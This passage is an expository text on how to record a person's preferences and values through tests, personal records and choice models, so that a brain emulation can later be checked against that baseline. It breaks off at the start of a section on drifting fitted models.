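Suppose a woman values a 50% chance of $100 at about $35. She sees a list of ten choices between this gamble and a sure sum, which rises from $10 to $100 in steps of $10. She takes the sure sum whenever it is $40 or more, which is seven times. An emulation that answered at random would take it about five times, as if it valued the gamble at between $50 and $60, so it would seem to have become a risk-taker. If the sure sums had instead run from $5 to $50 in steps of $5, the woman would have taken the sure sum three times and the random emulation still about five, so the same fault would have made the emulation seem more cautious than her.

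*Cognitive abilities affect decision errors but not risk preferences* (Mechera-Ostrovsky, Heinke and colleagues, 2022) shows that errors have been mistaken for risk preferences in research on living people. Some studies had reported that people with lower cognitive ability avoid risk, and others that they seek it. The meta-analysis covered 30 studies and 62 effects and found no credible link between ability and risk aversion. People with lower ability made more errors, and most risk tasks score random choices as risk seeking. The apparent links in individual studies came from bias in the tasks.

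The remedy is to use both kinds of list. A real change in attitude to risk should shift the answers to both in the same direction, while random answering should shift them in opposite directions.

Memory faults can produce more specific effects. In *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making*, McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues (2016) gave dilemmas to people with damage to the hippocampus, a structure essential for forming memories and imagining scenes. These patients approved of sacrifices significantly less often than the control group, the reverse of what happens after vmPFC damage. An emulation with a similar fault might seem to have acquired stricter principles.

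*Does ventromedial prefrontal cortex damage really increase impulsiveness?* (Mok, Green and colleagues, 2021) compared eight people with vmPFC damage, ten with damage to the medial temporal lobe (which contains the hippocampus) and 30 healthy people. Both patient groups discounted uncertain rewards less than the healthy group, so they were readier to gamble. Only the vmPFC group also discounted delayed rewards more steeply, so they were less willing to wait. If an emulation gambled more readily than the original person but was no less willing to wait, it would therefore be reasonable to look for a memory fault first, though the groups are too small to support a firm rule.

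Erratic choice isn't always a cognitive problem, either. *Ventromedial frontal lobe damage disrupts the accuracy but not the speed* (Henri-Bhargava et al., 2012) cites earlier work in which people with vmPFC damage contradicted themselves more often when choosing between foods, colours or famous people. For example, someone might prefer apples to pears and pears to plums, then choose plums over apples. Anyone who can see an apple and a plum has the information they need to choose, so the person's preferences are probably unstable. Short tests of memory and comprehension in every session would help researchers tell whether erratic choices come from a cognitive problem or from unstable preferences.

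### Which measures respond to which errors

In the table, "shown" means that at least one study found an average difference in people with a comparable fault. The measure might still miss the fault in an individual. "Plausible" entries are inferences from how the task works.

| Measure | Less concern for others | Faulty valuation of rewards | Loss of drive | Memory fault | Random answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
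| Hard personal dilemmas | Shown | Unknown | Plausible | Shown, in the opposite direction | Plausible |
| Easy or impersonal dilemmas | Missed in one study | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Plausible |
| Giving in a dictator game, repaying in a trust game | Shown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Plausible |
| Delay discounting | Unknown | Shown, with null results | Unknown | No change in one study | Plausible |
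| Choices between uncertain rewards | Unknown | Shown | Unknown | Shown | Shown |
| Self-ratings and value questionnaires | Unknown | Missed in one study | Plausible | Unknown | Plausible |
| Working for a reward (not yet in the battery) | Plausible, if others benefit | Plausible | Plausible | Unknown | Plausible |

The column for loss of drive has no "shown" in it, although the emulation with the dopamine fault would have exactly that problem.

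### Faults the battery would miss

In nearly every task so far, a person chooses from two or more options they are given. An emulation that never started anything by itself could still choose sensibly when asked. EVR's difficulties likewise appeared when he had to organize his own life.

Choices about effort come closer to measuring drive. Escobar and colleagues tested them alongside choices about delay and risk. They counted how many steps each student could walk in a minute, then offered a choice between a small reward for walking that many steps and 3,000 pesos for walking up to two hours' worth. Students differed considerably, which helps identify an individual, and the group's average was stable across the three sessions. How students discounted effort was only weakly related to how they discounted delay, so a test of patience can't replace a test of effort.

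Their students only imagined the walking, so an emulation could answer from memory. A baseline should use actual work. The person could sort photographs for small payments, each requiring more sorting than the last, until they chose to stop. The stopping point would measure drive and persistence together. Desk work would be more reliable than walking, because a simulated body might tire differently from a real one. Some rounds could pay a charity or a relative instead, to show whether a loss of effort was general or limited to helping others.

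Testing whether someone persists without supervision requires a less structured task. In the multiple errands test, which Schneider and Koenigs describe, people go to a shopping centre with a list of errands and decide for themselves how to complete them. Patients with frontal damage worked inefficiently and broke the rules, and a later study linked these problems specifically to the vmPFC. Both the person and the emulation could take the test in a virtual shopping centre, but the errands would have to vary between sessions because anyone does better in a building they already know.

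Fellows and Farah used another quick test that may detect apathy. They asked people to name five events that might happen in the rest of their lives and to say when. The furthest event was on average 5.6 years away for people with vmPFC damage and 10 years away for people with damage outside the frontal lobes. A shorter horizon was associated with apathy rather than impulsivity. But the test is flawed for an emulation, which might have good reason to expect a very different lifespan.

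The games would also miss a change in attachment, because they are played with strangers. To measure it, researchers could ask a man how much of his own money he would give up so that his sister, an old friend, a colleague or a stranger would receive $50, and then carry out one of his answers. If he would give up $40 for his sister but his emulation only $10, while their other answers matched, that would suggest a weaker attachment to her rather than a general loss of generosity. Relatives could also rate the man's warmth and initiative before the scan and the emulation's afterwards. Koenigs and colleagues used relatives' reports in this way. Such reports don't depend on the patient noticing the change.

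Willingness to punish wrongdoing on someone else's behalf is a smaller omission. In *Altered third-party punishment in Huntington's disease*, patients with this inherited brain disease spent less than others on punishing unfairness between two other players but responded normally to unfair offers made to themselves, so an ultimatum game alone would have missed the difference.

Some of these additions already exist. *EMOTICOM* is a set of short tests for emotion, motivation, impulsivity and social cognition. It includes one-player versions of the ultimatum game and the prisoner's dilemma, which its designers made because the usual versions take a long time and need several players. The one-player format also helps when testing an emulation, because nobody has to find it a human opponent.

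## Recording the baseline and adding personal records

A battery that covers patience, risk, values, moral judgment, generosity and effort takes about 100 minutes. After some practice, the person could reasonably take it six times, four weeks apart. This schedule is extrapolated from retest studies, which support using several well-spaced sessions.

| Part of the session | Minutes |
|---|---|
| Notes on the person's state, with short tests of memory and comprehension | 10 |
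| Kirby's questionnaire and an adjusting task for patience | 10 |
| Two lottery lists and self-ratings of risk-taking | 15 |
| Human Values Scale and MFQ-2 | 10 |
| 20 dilemmas and 60 kidney choices | 25 |
| Economic games, some of them paid, with questions about what others will do | 20 |
| Sorting photographs for payment | 10 |

Each visit lasts two hours, including a 20-minute break. People may answer the last tasks differently because they are tired, so the emulation should get the tasks in the same order, with the break in the same place.

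### Rotating the questions

Someone who answered the same questions every month would soon repeat answers from memory, but researchers need to repeat some questions to measure how often the person gives the same answer and work out the retest ceiling. Parallel forms, which are sets of different questions that measure the same thing about equally well, are a compromise. The person could take three forms in the order A, B, C, A, B, C, so that each question came back after 12 weeks.

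Parallel questions about patience are easy to write. Someone who prefers $60 in 30 days to $50 today has a discount rate (k) below 0.0067, and a choice between $54 in 30 days and $45 today tests the same rate. Parallel dilemmas are harder to write, because changing the names leaves the story recognisable and a new story may get a different answer because its details differ. Researchers should try out the forms on other volunteers first, and should compare the emulation's answers on form A only with the person's answers on form A. The values questionnaires have fixed wording, so the person has to answer the same items each time.

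How well the emulation remembers its old answers depends on how much time it has experienced since giving them, even if the brain spent 40 years in storage. If the person took form C a week before the scan and the emulation takes it on its second day, only about nine days have passed for the emulation, and it may recall answers that the person would have forgotten after 12 weeks. The last full session should therefore be at least 12 weeks before the scan where possible, and the emulation should start with the form the person took longest ago.

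### Sleep, food, pain and medication

At the start of each session, the person should write down how long they slept, when they last ate, and their mood and pain on a scale from 0 to 10. They should also list every drug they have taken, including alcohol, caffeine and nicotine, with the dose and time. This all takes about two minutes. Fasting and drugs have shifted people's choices in experiments.

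Six sessions are too few to estimate how each of these states affects one person, so researchers could not correct the scores for a bad night's sleep. It is safer to hold constant whatever the builders can reproduce. The person could always come at the same time of day, two hours after a meal and on their usual medication. Mood and sleep should vary as they normally do, because recording only on good days would make the within-person noise look too small. Researchers should postpone a session if the person has a fever or has just had a death in the family. They need to set the rules for this in advance, so that nobody drops a session because of the answers.

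### People who are ill or dying

Many people would probably agree to a destructive scan only when they were close to death, and their last sessions might reflect pain, morphine or confusion. Comparing an emulation with a baseline from those weeks would test something different from comparing it with one from healthier years. Suppose a man gave a stranger $8 out of $20 at the age of 60, and $13 at 70, when he had early dementia. An emulation that gives $13 is an accurate copy of the scanned brain, but it may not have the values he hoped to preserve. Researchers who had only the late record wouldn't know that anything had changed, while those who had only the early record might blame the scan for the effects of the disease.

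Such changes can begin long before a diagnosis. *Early Behavioral Markers of Loss of Financial Capacity* (Trendl, Anwyl-Irvine and colleagues, 2025) compared the bank records of 16,742 people in England who lost the capacity to manage their money with those of 50,226 similar people with no known loss. On average, the first group started making more payments to charity ten years before someone else registered to take over their finances. They cut back on hobbies seven years before, but their financial errors increased only in the last two years. The data covered only those ten years, so some changes may have started earlier.

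The differences were often small. In the last five years, the gap for payments to animal charities was only 1.1 percentage points, too little to identify a change in one person. Trendl and colleagues also suggest that some of the extra giving came from cold calls or forgotten direct debits rather than greater generosity. Still, a person's choices may shift years before they fail a memory test, so the baseline should begin while they are healthy, ideally more than a decade before they expect to need it. Yearly sessions after that would also show how the person was already changing before the scan.

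Doctors face a related problem when patients can no longer say which treatment they want. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, note that nobody can confirm a prediction with the patient, and that even a patient who recovers may answer differently than they would have before. They propose studying people close to losing capacity. Researchers would predict their preferences from older data, compare the predictions with what they say shortly before losing capacity, and ask again if they recover. Hospitals could likewise give the value battery to patients before, during and after a serious illness to measure how much illness alone changes their answers.

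A dying person could take a 30-minute version with Kirby's questionnaire, the Social Value Orientation slider and a dozen moral cases. If the person failed the comprehension questions, researchers should keep the answers but not treat them as evidence of the person's values.

### Held-out questions and sealed data

The builders will have to adjust the emulation, and if they can see the baseline answers, they may adjust it until it reproduces them. Software that imitates people raises the same problem. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026) uses Twin-2K-500, a dataset in which Toubia and colleagues recorded more than 2,000 people's answers. A language model receives a person's answers to 500 questions and has to predict their answers to 88 others across 17 tasks.

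*Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?* also uses held-out questions. The researchers used the answers of real people with a history of cancer to generate 50 synthetic patients, each of whom chose between two treatments 48 times. In two of the experiments, GPT-4 had to predict 20 held-out choices.

An independent group should pick the held-out items at random from each type of question. It should also hold out at least one whole task, such as the trust game, because builders who tune the emulation on some questions about patience also tune it for the rest. The person needs to answer the held-out items twice to give them a retest ceiling. If the person repeats 80% of their answers, a perfect copy would usually match between 72% and 88% of 100 held-out answers. With only 25 items, the range would be 64% to 96%, which is too wide to be much use.

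The emulation may remember the baseline answers and could reveal them to the builders. The builders should not discuss the baseline sessions with it before the final test, and an outside group should log their conversations with it.

Before the scan, the researchers should also write an analysis plan stating which scores they will compare, how they will handle missing sessions and how large a difference will count as a mismatch. Otherwise, someone who wanted the emulation to pass could pick the measures after seeing the results. They can then publish a cryptographic hash of the plan and the data, a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed a single character. The answers may have to stay secret for decades, and encryption that is secure now may not last that long, so it would be sensible to leave offline copies with custodians who have no part in building the emulation. The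 copies should include the test software, so that the wording and layout survive too.

A full schedule for someone who is scanned ten years after starting might look like this:

| When | What the person does | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Month 1 | Two practice sessions with questions that never return | 4 |
| Months 2 to 7 | Six full sessions, four weeks apart | 12 |
| Months 3 and 6 | 100 held-out questions, answered twice | 0.5 |
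| Month 8 | Interviews about past decisions, and permission to use records | 6 |
| Years 2 to 10 | One full session a year | 18 |
| Last weeks | Three short sessions, if the person is well enough | 1.5 |
| Total | | 42 |

More than half of the work falls in the first eight months. A person who had to be scanned at short notice could do the six full sessions in six weeks, but would remember more of their earlier answers.

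### What digital records reveal about a person

Personal records, such as bank statements and messages, can cover behaviour that even 42 hours of tests would miss.

Most research on such records tests whether they can predict how people describe their own personalities, usually on the Big Five traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. In *Computer-based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans* (2015), Wu Youyou and colleagues predicted personality from the Facebook Likes of 86,220 volunteers who had completed a 100-item questionnaire. The computer's predictions correlated with the volunteers' self-ratings at 0.56, compared with 0.49 for judgments by their Facebook friends. According to the University of Cambridge's *Facebook's Infection*, an article about the research, the computer needed 10 Likes to judge more accurately than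 a colleague, 70 for a friend, 150 for a family member and 300 for a spouse. The friends and relatives had answered only ten questions each, so they may have known more about the volunteers than their scores suggest.

Spending reveals less. *Can Psychological Traits Be Inferred from Spending?* (Gladstone, Matz and Lemaire, 2019) combined two million bank transactions with questionnaires from 2,193 users of a British money management app. The average correlation between predicted and actual scores was 0.15 for the Big Five and 0.33 for materialism. Across all the traits studied, the average rose only from 0.15 with one month of data to 0.19 with six months. People who donated more tended to be more agreeable and less materialistic.

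These correlations are low for judging one person. A correlation of 0.56 makes the typical error only about 17% smaller than if researchers guessed that everyone was average. A correlation of 0.33 makes it 6% smaller, and one of 0.15 makes it 1% smaller.

Language models can estimate personality from a person's own words, but the results depend heavily on the kind of text. *Inferring Personality From Social Media Activity Using Large Language Models* (Marengo, Montag and Settanni, 2025) used GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro to rate 1,214 Italians from two years of their Facebook posts. The combined ratings correlated with self-ratings at only 0.18 to 0.31, even after correction for noise in the questionnaire. The two models' ratings correlated with each other at 0.58 to 0.83, so agreement between models is poor evidence that their ratings are accurate. *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative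 AI scoring of brief open-ended text* (Wright, Ringwald and colleagues, 2026) used seven models to score spontaneous streams of thought and daily video diaries. Those scores matched self-ratings about as well as, or better than, ratings by people who know the person usually do. A few minutes of spoken diary after each session would therefore be worth adding to the baseline.

*Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) warns against judging such predictions by their average error. Models that had read a person's text often gave answers close to the population average, which keeps the error low for most people without capturing anything individual.

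### What friends and relatives know

Friends see behaviour that a person may not notice or admit, but their descriptions differ considerably from the person's own. *How are personality trait and profile agreement related?* compared the two on 30 narrow traits in four countries. The average correlation ranged from 0.32 in Germany to 0.47 in Estonia. Agreement was highest for assertiveness (0.56) and lowest for openness to re-examining one's values (0.32). Knowing someone for a long time does not guarantee much closer agreement. In *Development and validation of a multi-dimensional measure of intellectual humility*, informants had known the people they described for 14 years on average, and agreement on the four intellectual humility scales ranged from 0.28 to 0.47.

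Relatives also often wrongly predict a person's specific choices. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006), a review of 16 studies with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates, found that surrogates correctly predicted which treatments the patient would want 68% of the time. They did no better if the patient had chosen them or had discussed the subject with them beforehand. A relative's prediction is therefore a poor substitute for the person's own answer.

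Friends are more useful for comparing the emulation with the person. If a friend thought a man was meaner than he considered himself, that opinion should affect the friend's ratings of the man and his emulation equally. But a grieving widow may want the emulation to be her husband, and an heir may want it to fail. To reduce this bias, researchers could record conversations with the person before the scan, mix the transcripts with those of conversations with the emulation, and ask friends to rate them without knowing which is which. Several friends should take part, and each should rate the person at least twice so that researchers know how much each friend's ratings vary.

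### What records add, and what distorts them

Personal records have three advantages over laboratory tests: the stakes were real, the records may cover decades, and the person was not trying to impress a researcher. The uses in the table are extrapolations.

| Record | What it could show | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Bank transactions | Saving, gambling, support for relatives | Rent and food leave some people little choice |
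| Donations | Which causes the person paid to help | The refusals are missing |
| Messages | Reasons the person gave before deciding | Jokes, and words meant to please the reader |
| Calendars | Time promised to other people | Plans may not have happened |
| Location data | Visits, and habits nobody noticed | An emulation has no journey to work |

Income and family limit how far spending reflects values. Gladstone and colleagues point out that people spend much of their money on fixed costs, partners and children. They also found people in deprived areas slightly harder to predict, perhaps because those areas offer fewer ways to spend money according to taste.

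A bank account often doesn't show one person's spending alone, or all of it. About 63% of the people in Trendl and colleagues' study held a joint account, so a donation might have been the other holder's idea. Other people spread their money across several banks. In *Does variety in hedonic spending improve happiness?*, 912 of 1,013 bank customers agreed to link their records to a survey, but only 617 remained after the researchers excluded those whose main account was elsewhere.

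*Susceptibility to social influence predicts behavior on Facebook* reports that people who are more easily influenced by others were more likely to like popular topics that their friends had already liked. A Like may therefore reflect a person's friends, and what the platform displayed, as much as the person.

Bainbridge observed that people may be unaware of habits such as their usual route home, so location data can reveal what questionnaires miss. *Money Walks* found that where and when 10,000 customers used their credit cards was associated with overspending and late payment. But an emulation that never goes to a shop has no comparable pattern. Records of regular visits to an elderly mother are more useful, because an emulation could still choose to call her.

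### Turning a past decision into a test

In *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, Marchegiani (2026) argues against training a language model on a patient's messages to predict which treatment they would choose. If the messages express a relevant preference, doctors and relatives can read them directly, and if they don't, the model will rely on what people in general prefer. Training also discards who the patient was writing to, when, and whether they were joking. Marchegiani instead proposes software that finds relevant statements and displays them word for word with their date, context and source. Researchers could use a similar search to find past decisions for a baseline.

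Suppose a woman inherited £3,000 in 2019. Her bank statement shows that she gave £1,000 to a hospice and put the rest towards her mortgage, and her messages show that she had also considered a new kitchen. Researchers would first reconstruct what she knew then, including her income, debts and savings. They would then write a similar problem with a different sum, source of money and charity, and ask her what she would do. If her answer now differs from what she did in 2019, an emulation's departure from the 2019 decision should not count as an error. Asking strangers the same question would show whether her choice is distinctive enough to help identify her.

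An inbox full of charity appeals is a good source of such problems. A bank statement shows only that someone gave to six charities, while the inbox may show 34 others that they ignored. Researchers could show the emulation all 40 appeals, with the names changed, and ask which it would support. They should select the appeals by a fixed rule, such as taking every one that arrived in an odd-numbered month, because the decisions that people remember and talk about are rarely typical.

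The emulation will probably remember the inheritance, so its answer may show only that its memory works. Decisions the person has forgotten are a better test of values, such as which of two sponsored runs they supported nine years ago. Patterns the person never noticed are better still. Few people could say what share of their income they gave away over five years, or whether they answered their sister's messages faster than their employer's, so an emulation could not recall the answer.

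Asking the person what they remember may revive the memory. Researchers could ask about a random sample of old decisions, without revealing what the person chose, and leave the rest alone. If the person had forgotten nearly every small donation in the sample, they had probably forgotten most of the other small donations too. Researchers would then put the sampled decisions in the remembered group.

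Scoring remembered and forgotten decisions separately can help locate a fault. Suppose a woman's answers before the scan match 90% of the decisions she remembers and 80% of 50 decisions she has forgotten, while her emulation's answers match 95% and 60%. The emulation's memory seems sound, but it no longer chooses as she did. The 20-point drop on forgotten decisions is slightly larger than the 18 points that noise would usually explain with 50 decisions.

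Builders must not tune the emulation on any record that will later be used to test it. Private messages can go into the sealed archive. Anyone can read public posts, so they cannot be sealed and should not count as held-out evidence.

### Privacy

A value baseline is unusually dangerous if stolen, because it records how much money would persuade someone to harm a stranger, which appeals they cannot resist and when they give in to temptation. Gladstone and colleagues worry that companies could use spending data to find people with little self-control and advertise gambling to them. Someone with a stolen baseline could manipulate the person during their life and the emulation afterwards, since a good copy would have the same weaknesses.

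The person can consent to the use of their own records, but their messages also contain private details about other people, such as a friend's divorce, a colleague's illness or a spouse's debts. Researchers could ask the people who appear most often for permission and replace everyone else's names with roles such as "cousin". After writing the test problems, the researchers could delete the original messages and keep only the passages needed to check each problem. Friends who describe the person's faults should know beforehand whether the emulation will be able to read what they said.

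Software should search the records on a computer that the researchers control. Marengo and colleagues recommend that future studies consider models that run locally. They sent their volunteers' posts to outside companies, which said they kept such data for up to 30 or 55 days.

The person should be free to withhold records, but this can bias the evidence. If a man removed every sign that he had refused to lend money to his brother, an emulation that also refused would look faulty. Researchers could note how many records a person removed and of what kind, without keeping the contents. The person should also decide before the scan who may open the archive and whether the emulation will ever control it. Afterwards, the emulation might claim control as the person's successor, even though the archive would hold the evidence for judging how well it preserved the person's values.

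## Telling changed preferences from noisier choices

An emulation might choose differently from the original person because it wants something different, or because it wants the same things but chooses less consistently. In the second case, averaging over enough choices would recover its values. The percentage of matching answers can fall in either case, so researchers need a model that estimates preferences and choice noise separately.

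### The logistic choice rule

Many models of choice assume that the more someone prefers an option, the more often they choose it. The logistic choice rule puts this as:

P = 1/(1 + exp(−β × D))

P is the probability of choosing an option, and D is how much more that option is worth to the person than the alternative. β measures how strongly choices depend on that difference. If β is high, even a small difference makes the person almost certain to choose the option they value more. If β is close to 0, they choose each option about half the time, so a low β means more choice noise.

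Suppose a man can take $50 now or $100 in 30 days. If his discount rate (k) is 0.01, the delayed $100 is worth about $77 to him now, $27 more than the $50. With a β of 0.1, he waits 94% of the time, but his emulation waits only 75% of the time. The emulation may have become less patient, with a k of about 0.021, which would make the delayed $100 worth only $61. Or it may be as patient as he was but noisier, with a β of about 0.041. Asking the same question a thousand more times would not distinguish these explanations, because both predict 75%.

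Researchers can tell an impatient emulation from a noisy one by asking a different question. Offered $80 now or the same $100 in 30 days, an impatient emulation would wait 13% of the time and a noisy one 47%. With 20 answers, researchers could treat five or fewer decisions to wait as a sign of impatience and six or more as a sign of noise. They would be right about 96% of the time in either case, assuming they already knew the 75% figure exactly.

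### Choosing questions on both sides of indifference

The man is indifferent when the immediate offer is about $77. An emulation that is more impatient than he is will be less likely to wait at any offer. Noise moves every probability of waiting towards 50%, so it makes the emulation less likely to wait when the offer is below $77 and more likely to wait when it is above. Because the two faults have the same effect below $77 but opposite effects above it, a baseline needs questions on both sides of the person's indifference point.

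An emulation could also make slips, which economists call trembles, such as misreading a question or pressing the wrong button. Trembles are equally likely on easy and hard questions, whereas a low β causes more errors on hard ones. The table shows how often the man and three faulty emulations would wait for the $100. The third emulation has his k and β but reverses its intended choice 21% of the time.

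| Immediate offer | Original | Less patient | Noisier | Makes slips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 99.9% | 99% | 94% | 79% |
| $50 | 94% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| $80 | 42% | 13% | 47% | 46% |
| $95 | 14% | 3% | 32% | 29% |

The $95 question distinguishes impatience from noise, and the $10 question distinguishes noise from slips. Slips suggest a cognitive error. A low β could mean the same, or it could mean that the emulation cares less about the difference between the options.

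Both k and β may have changed. Researchers can solve for the two together by converting each probability into log odds, L = ln[P/(1 − P)], which the logistic rule makes equal to β × D. For two immediate offers, *m*₁ and *m*₂, against the same delayed reward:

β = (L₁ − L₂)/(*m*₂ − *m*₁)

V = *m*₁ + L₁/β

V is what the delayed reward is worth now, and k can be calculated from it. If the emulation waited 75% of the time when offered $50 now and 30% of the time when offered $80 now, the log odds of waiting would be 1.10 and −0.85. That makes β about 0.065 and V about $67, so k is about 0.016. The emulation would be less patient than the man, and its choices would be noisier.

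Two numbers can always fit the answers to two questions perfectly, even if the model is wrong, so researchers need at least a third question to check it. They also need a wide range of offers. If the emulation's k had risen to 0.1, the delayed $100 would be worth only $25 to it, and every offer of $50 or more would be above its indifference point.

### Checking the estimates before the scan

If the questions are poorly chosen, different combinations of k and β can fit the answers about equally well. Suppose the man answers two questions 50 times each. With immediate offers of $50 and $60, both below his indifference point, the typical error would be about 0.07 in β, whose true value is 0.1, and about $14 in V. With offers of $60 and $94, those errors would fall to about 0.016 and $3.

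Researchers can check for this problem with a parameter recovery test. They choose values of k and β, simulate answers from them, fit the model to those answers and check whether the fitted values match the originals. If the fitted k is often too high for simulated people whose choices were only noisy, the same error would occur with an emulation. The test should use the questions and number of sessions planned for the baseline, and researchers should run it before the first session, while they can still change the questions.

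Success in this test shows only that the method works if people follow the model. One weak point is β, because it is measured per dollar. Under the model, with a β of 0.1, the man would almost never take $5,000 now over $10,000 in 30 days, but real people may well waver over large sums. Researchers should estimate β separately for each size of reward.

### How a cautious emulation can look bold

Apesteguia and Ballester (2015) proved in *Monotone Stochastic Choice Models* that the models economists most often use for risk-taking can predict that people become more likely to choose the riskier option as they become more averse to risk.

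In their example, someone chooses between $5 for certain and a gamble with a 10% chance of $60 and a 90% chance of $1. The model gives each amount of money, *m*, a utility of *m*^(1−ω)/(1 − ω), where ω is risk aversion, and applies the logistic rule to the difference in average utility. A person with an ω of about 0.19 is indifferent between the two options. As ω rises above that, the chance of gambling falls until ω reaches 0.75, then rises back towards 50%.

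The proof uses the fact that when ω is very large, the formula gives any amount above $1 a utility close to zero. The difference in utility between the options then also approaches zero, so under the logistic rule the chance of gambling approaches 50%. At some lower ω the person prefers the safe option, so the chance of gambling is below 50% there and must rise again as ω increases. The same thing happens with another common utility formula and with other kinds of random error. It holds for any pair of gambles that people can rank by riskiness, unless one gamble is simply better than the other.

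Apesteguia and Ballester recommend random parameter models, which put the randomness in the preference. Each time the person chooses, their risk aversion takes a value around its usual level, and they gamble if that value is below the indifference point. The chance of gambling then always falls as the usual level rises. The table compares the two models for the $5 example, with the parameter that controls randomness set to 1 in the logistic rule and 2.5 in the random parameter model (higher values mean less randomness).

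| Risk aversion (ω) | Chance of gambling, logistic rule | Chance of gambling, random parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.32 | 33% | 42% |
| 0.75 | 22% | 20% |
| 2 | 33% | 1% |
| 4 | 43% | Below 0.1% |

Suppose a woman gambled 22% of the time and her emulation gambles 33% of the time. Under the logistic rule, the emulation could have become bolder, with an ω of 0.32, or far more cautious, with an ω of 2. Larger payoffs make this ambiguity worse, because the chance of gambling starts to rise at a lower ω, which drops from 0.75 towards 0.19 as the amounts grow.

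Apesteguia and Ballester also fitted both models to the choices of 253 Danish adults. The estimated average risk aversion was 0.66 in the standard model and 0.75 in the random parameter model. For the most risk-averse fifth, the estimates were 1.47 and 1.87. The gap was larger for more risk-averse people, as expected from the proof, although their true risk aversion is unknown.

The Danish data also show clearly that an estimate of someone's preferences can depend on how much noise is assumed. For the more risk-averse half of the group, the standard model estimated a risk aversion of 1.03 when it also estimated the amount of noise. With the noise fixed at the level for the whole group, the estimate dropped to 0.69. The same restriction barely changed the random parameter model's estimate (1.23 against 1.27). Anyone who used the standard model and assumed that an emulation's choices were as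 noisy as the average person's could therefore badly misjudge its attitude to risk.

Random parameter models also have a drawback, because they predict that nobody picks an option that is worse in every respect, and people sometimes do. Adding a small chance of a tremble, in which the person chooses at random, solves this.

Tests of patience are safer. If one option pays immediately, as in Kirby's questionnaire, the chance of choosing to wait always falls as k rises. The problem can return if both payments are in the future, but for the payments offered to the Danes, it would affect only people with a discount rate of at least 425% a year. If the earlier payment were five years away instead of one month, it would affect people with rates from 24%, which is close to ordinary estimates. A baseline should therefore avoid choices between two distant dates. Apesteguia, Ballester and Gutiérrez-Daza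 (2024) have since introduced a random discounted expected utility model that covers risk and time preferences together.

### Pooling sessions and repeating measures

Ten choices about patience in one session are too few to estimate k and β well. A hierarchical model can combine the sessions by assuming that a person's k and β vary from session to session around a personal average, which makes the estimates more stable. Researchers should fit the emulation's sessions separately, because pooling them with the person's would hide part of any difference between the two.

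Duplicate measures also help correct for measurement error. In *Experimenting with Measurement Error*, Gillen, Snowberg and Yariv (2019) replicated three classic experiments using data from repeated surveys of students at the California Institute of Technology, and the results changed substantially when they corrected for it. A standard technique is to measure the same thing twice and use one measurement as an instrument for the other, so that the noise in each cancels out.

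Suppose a woman states how much she would give to each of 40 charities, and does so again some months later. Researchers then plot her emulation's amounts against her first set. If noise accounts for 30% of the variation in that first set, a perfect emulation would produce a slope of only 0.7. It would seem to distinguish less sharply than she did between causes she loved and causes she hardly cared about. The instrument corrects this:

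corrected slope = covariance(emulation, second set) ÷ covariance(first set, second set)

If noise in one set is unrelated to noise in the other, it drops out of both covariances, and the corrected slope for a perfect emulation is 1. A corrected slope of 0.6 would then suggest that the emulation's preferences between charities really had weakened. But if the woman remembered her first answers and repeated them, the two sets would share errors, and the correction would be too small.

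Repeating questions within a single session also helps distinguish the two. If the emulation's two sets of answers agree with each other but not with the person's, its preferences have probably changed. If they disagree with each other more than the person's did, its choices have become noisier.

### What response times add

A single choice doesn't show how strong a preference is or how likely the person is to choose the same way again, but Konovalov and Krajbich (2019) note in *Revealed strength of preference* that people often decide faster when their preferences are stronger.

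*Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2018) shows that data on how long a person takes to choose can replace assumptions about noise. Without either, the option someone chooses more often may not be the one they value more on average. In the paper's example, a person chooses between a sure payment of 1 and a 5% chance of 20, and their attitude to risk varies from one occasion to the next. They take the sure payment 60% of the time, when they value the gamble somewhat less than the payment. The other 40% of the time they value the gamble far more, so on average they value it slightly more.

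Response times can rule out this kind of lopsided noise. A woman might choose 100 times between giving to a hospice and giving to an animal shelter, and pick the hospice 60 times. Researchers then count how often she chose each charity in less than one second, less than two seconds, and so on. If she chose the hospice at least as often as the shelter at every cut-off, she values it at least as much on average, whatever form the noise takes. If 30 of her 40 shelter choices took less than two seconds, but only ten of her hospice choices did, the test is inconclusive. Those quick shelter choices might reflect moments when she strongly preferred the shelter.

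The method can also predict choices the person never made. Suppose she prefers both the hospice and a food bank to the shelter, but researchers never asked her to choose between the hospice and the food bank. For each of these two, they find the time by which she had chosen it over the shelter in half of all trials. If that time is shorter for the hospice, the method predicts she would choose the hospice over the food bank. The prediction requires the noise to be symmetric, meaning equally likely to favour either option.

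In *Improving Risky-Choice Predictions Using Response Times* (2023), Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani tested these predictions on two sets of choices between gambles. The method correctly predicted 76% and 72% of new choices, while the best standard models predicted at most 60% and 59%. To predict how often people would choose each option, they added the assumption that noise has the same form in every choice, and the method then lost its advantage. The method also needs people to make the same choice many times, so it would suit only a few important questions in a baseline.

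The main difficulty with an emulation is that its response times depend on how fast the computer runs it. If the whole simulation runs at half speed, every response takes twice as long, but the order of fast and slow responses stays the same, so researchers could still work out which option the emulation prefers. According to Alós-Ferrer and colleagues, the method also tolerates extra random delays, as long as they are unrelated to the choice and do not make strong preferences look slow. But if the software slowed down whenever more neurons were active, it might delay some kinds of decision more than others, and the method could fail.

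Comparing the emulation's speed with the person's is riskier. *Time is Knowledge* (Benkert, Liu and Netzer, 2024) sets out which conclusions depend on which assumptions about response times. One possible assumption is that strength of preference is related to speed in the same way in every group compared, which might well be false for a person and an emulation. If the person answered in two seconds and the emulation in four, the emulation might have weaker preferences, or its computer or simulated hand might be slow.

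Measuring response times in simulated time rather than laboratory time would remove the effect of the computer's speed. Researchers could also time the person and the emulation on questions that involve no preference, such as which of two numbers is larger. If the emulation were just as much slower than the person on those questions, its slower choices would be poor evidence that its preferences had weakened.

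### When people's fitted models drift

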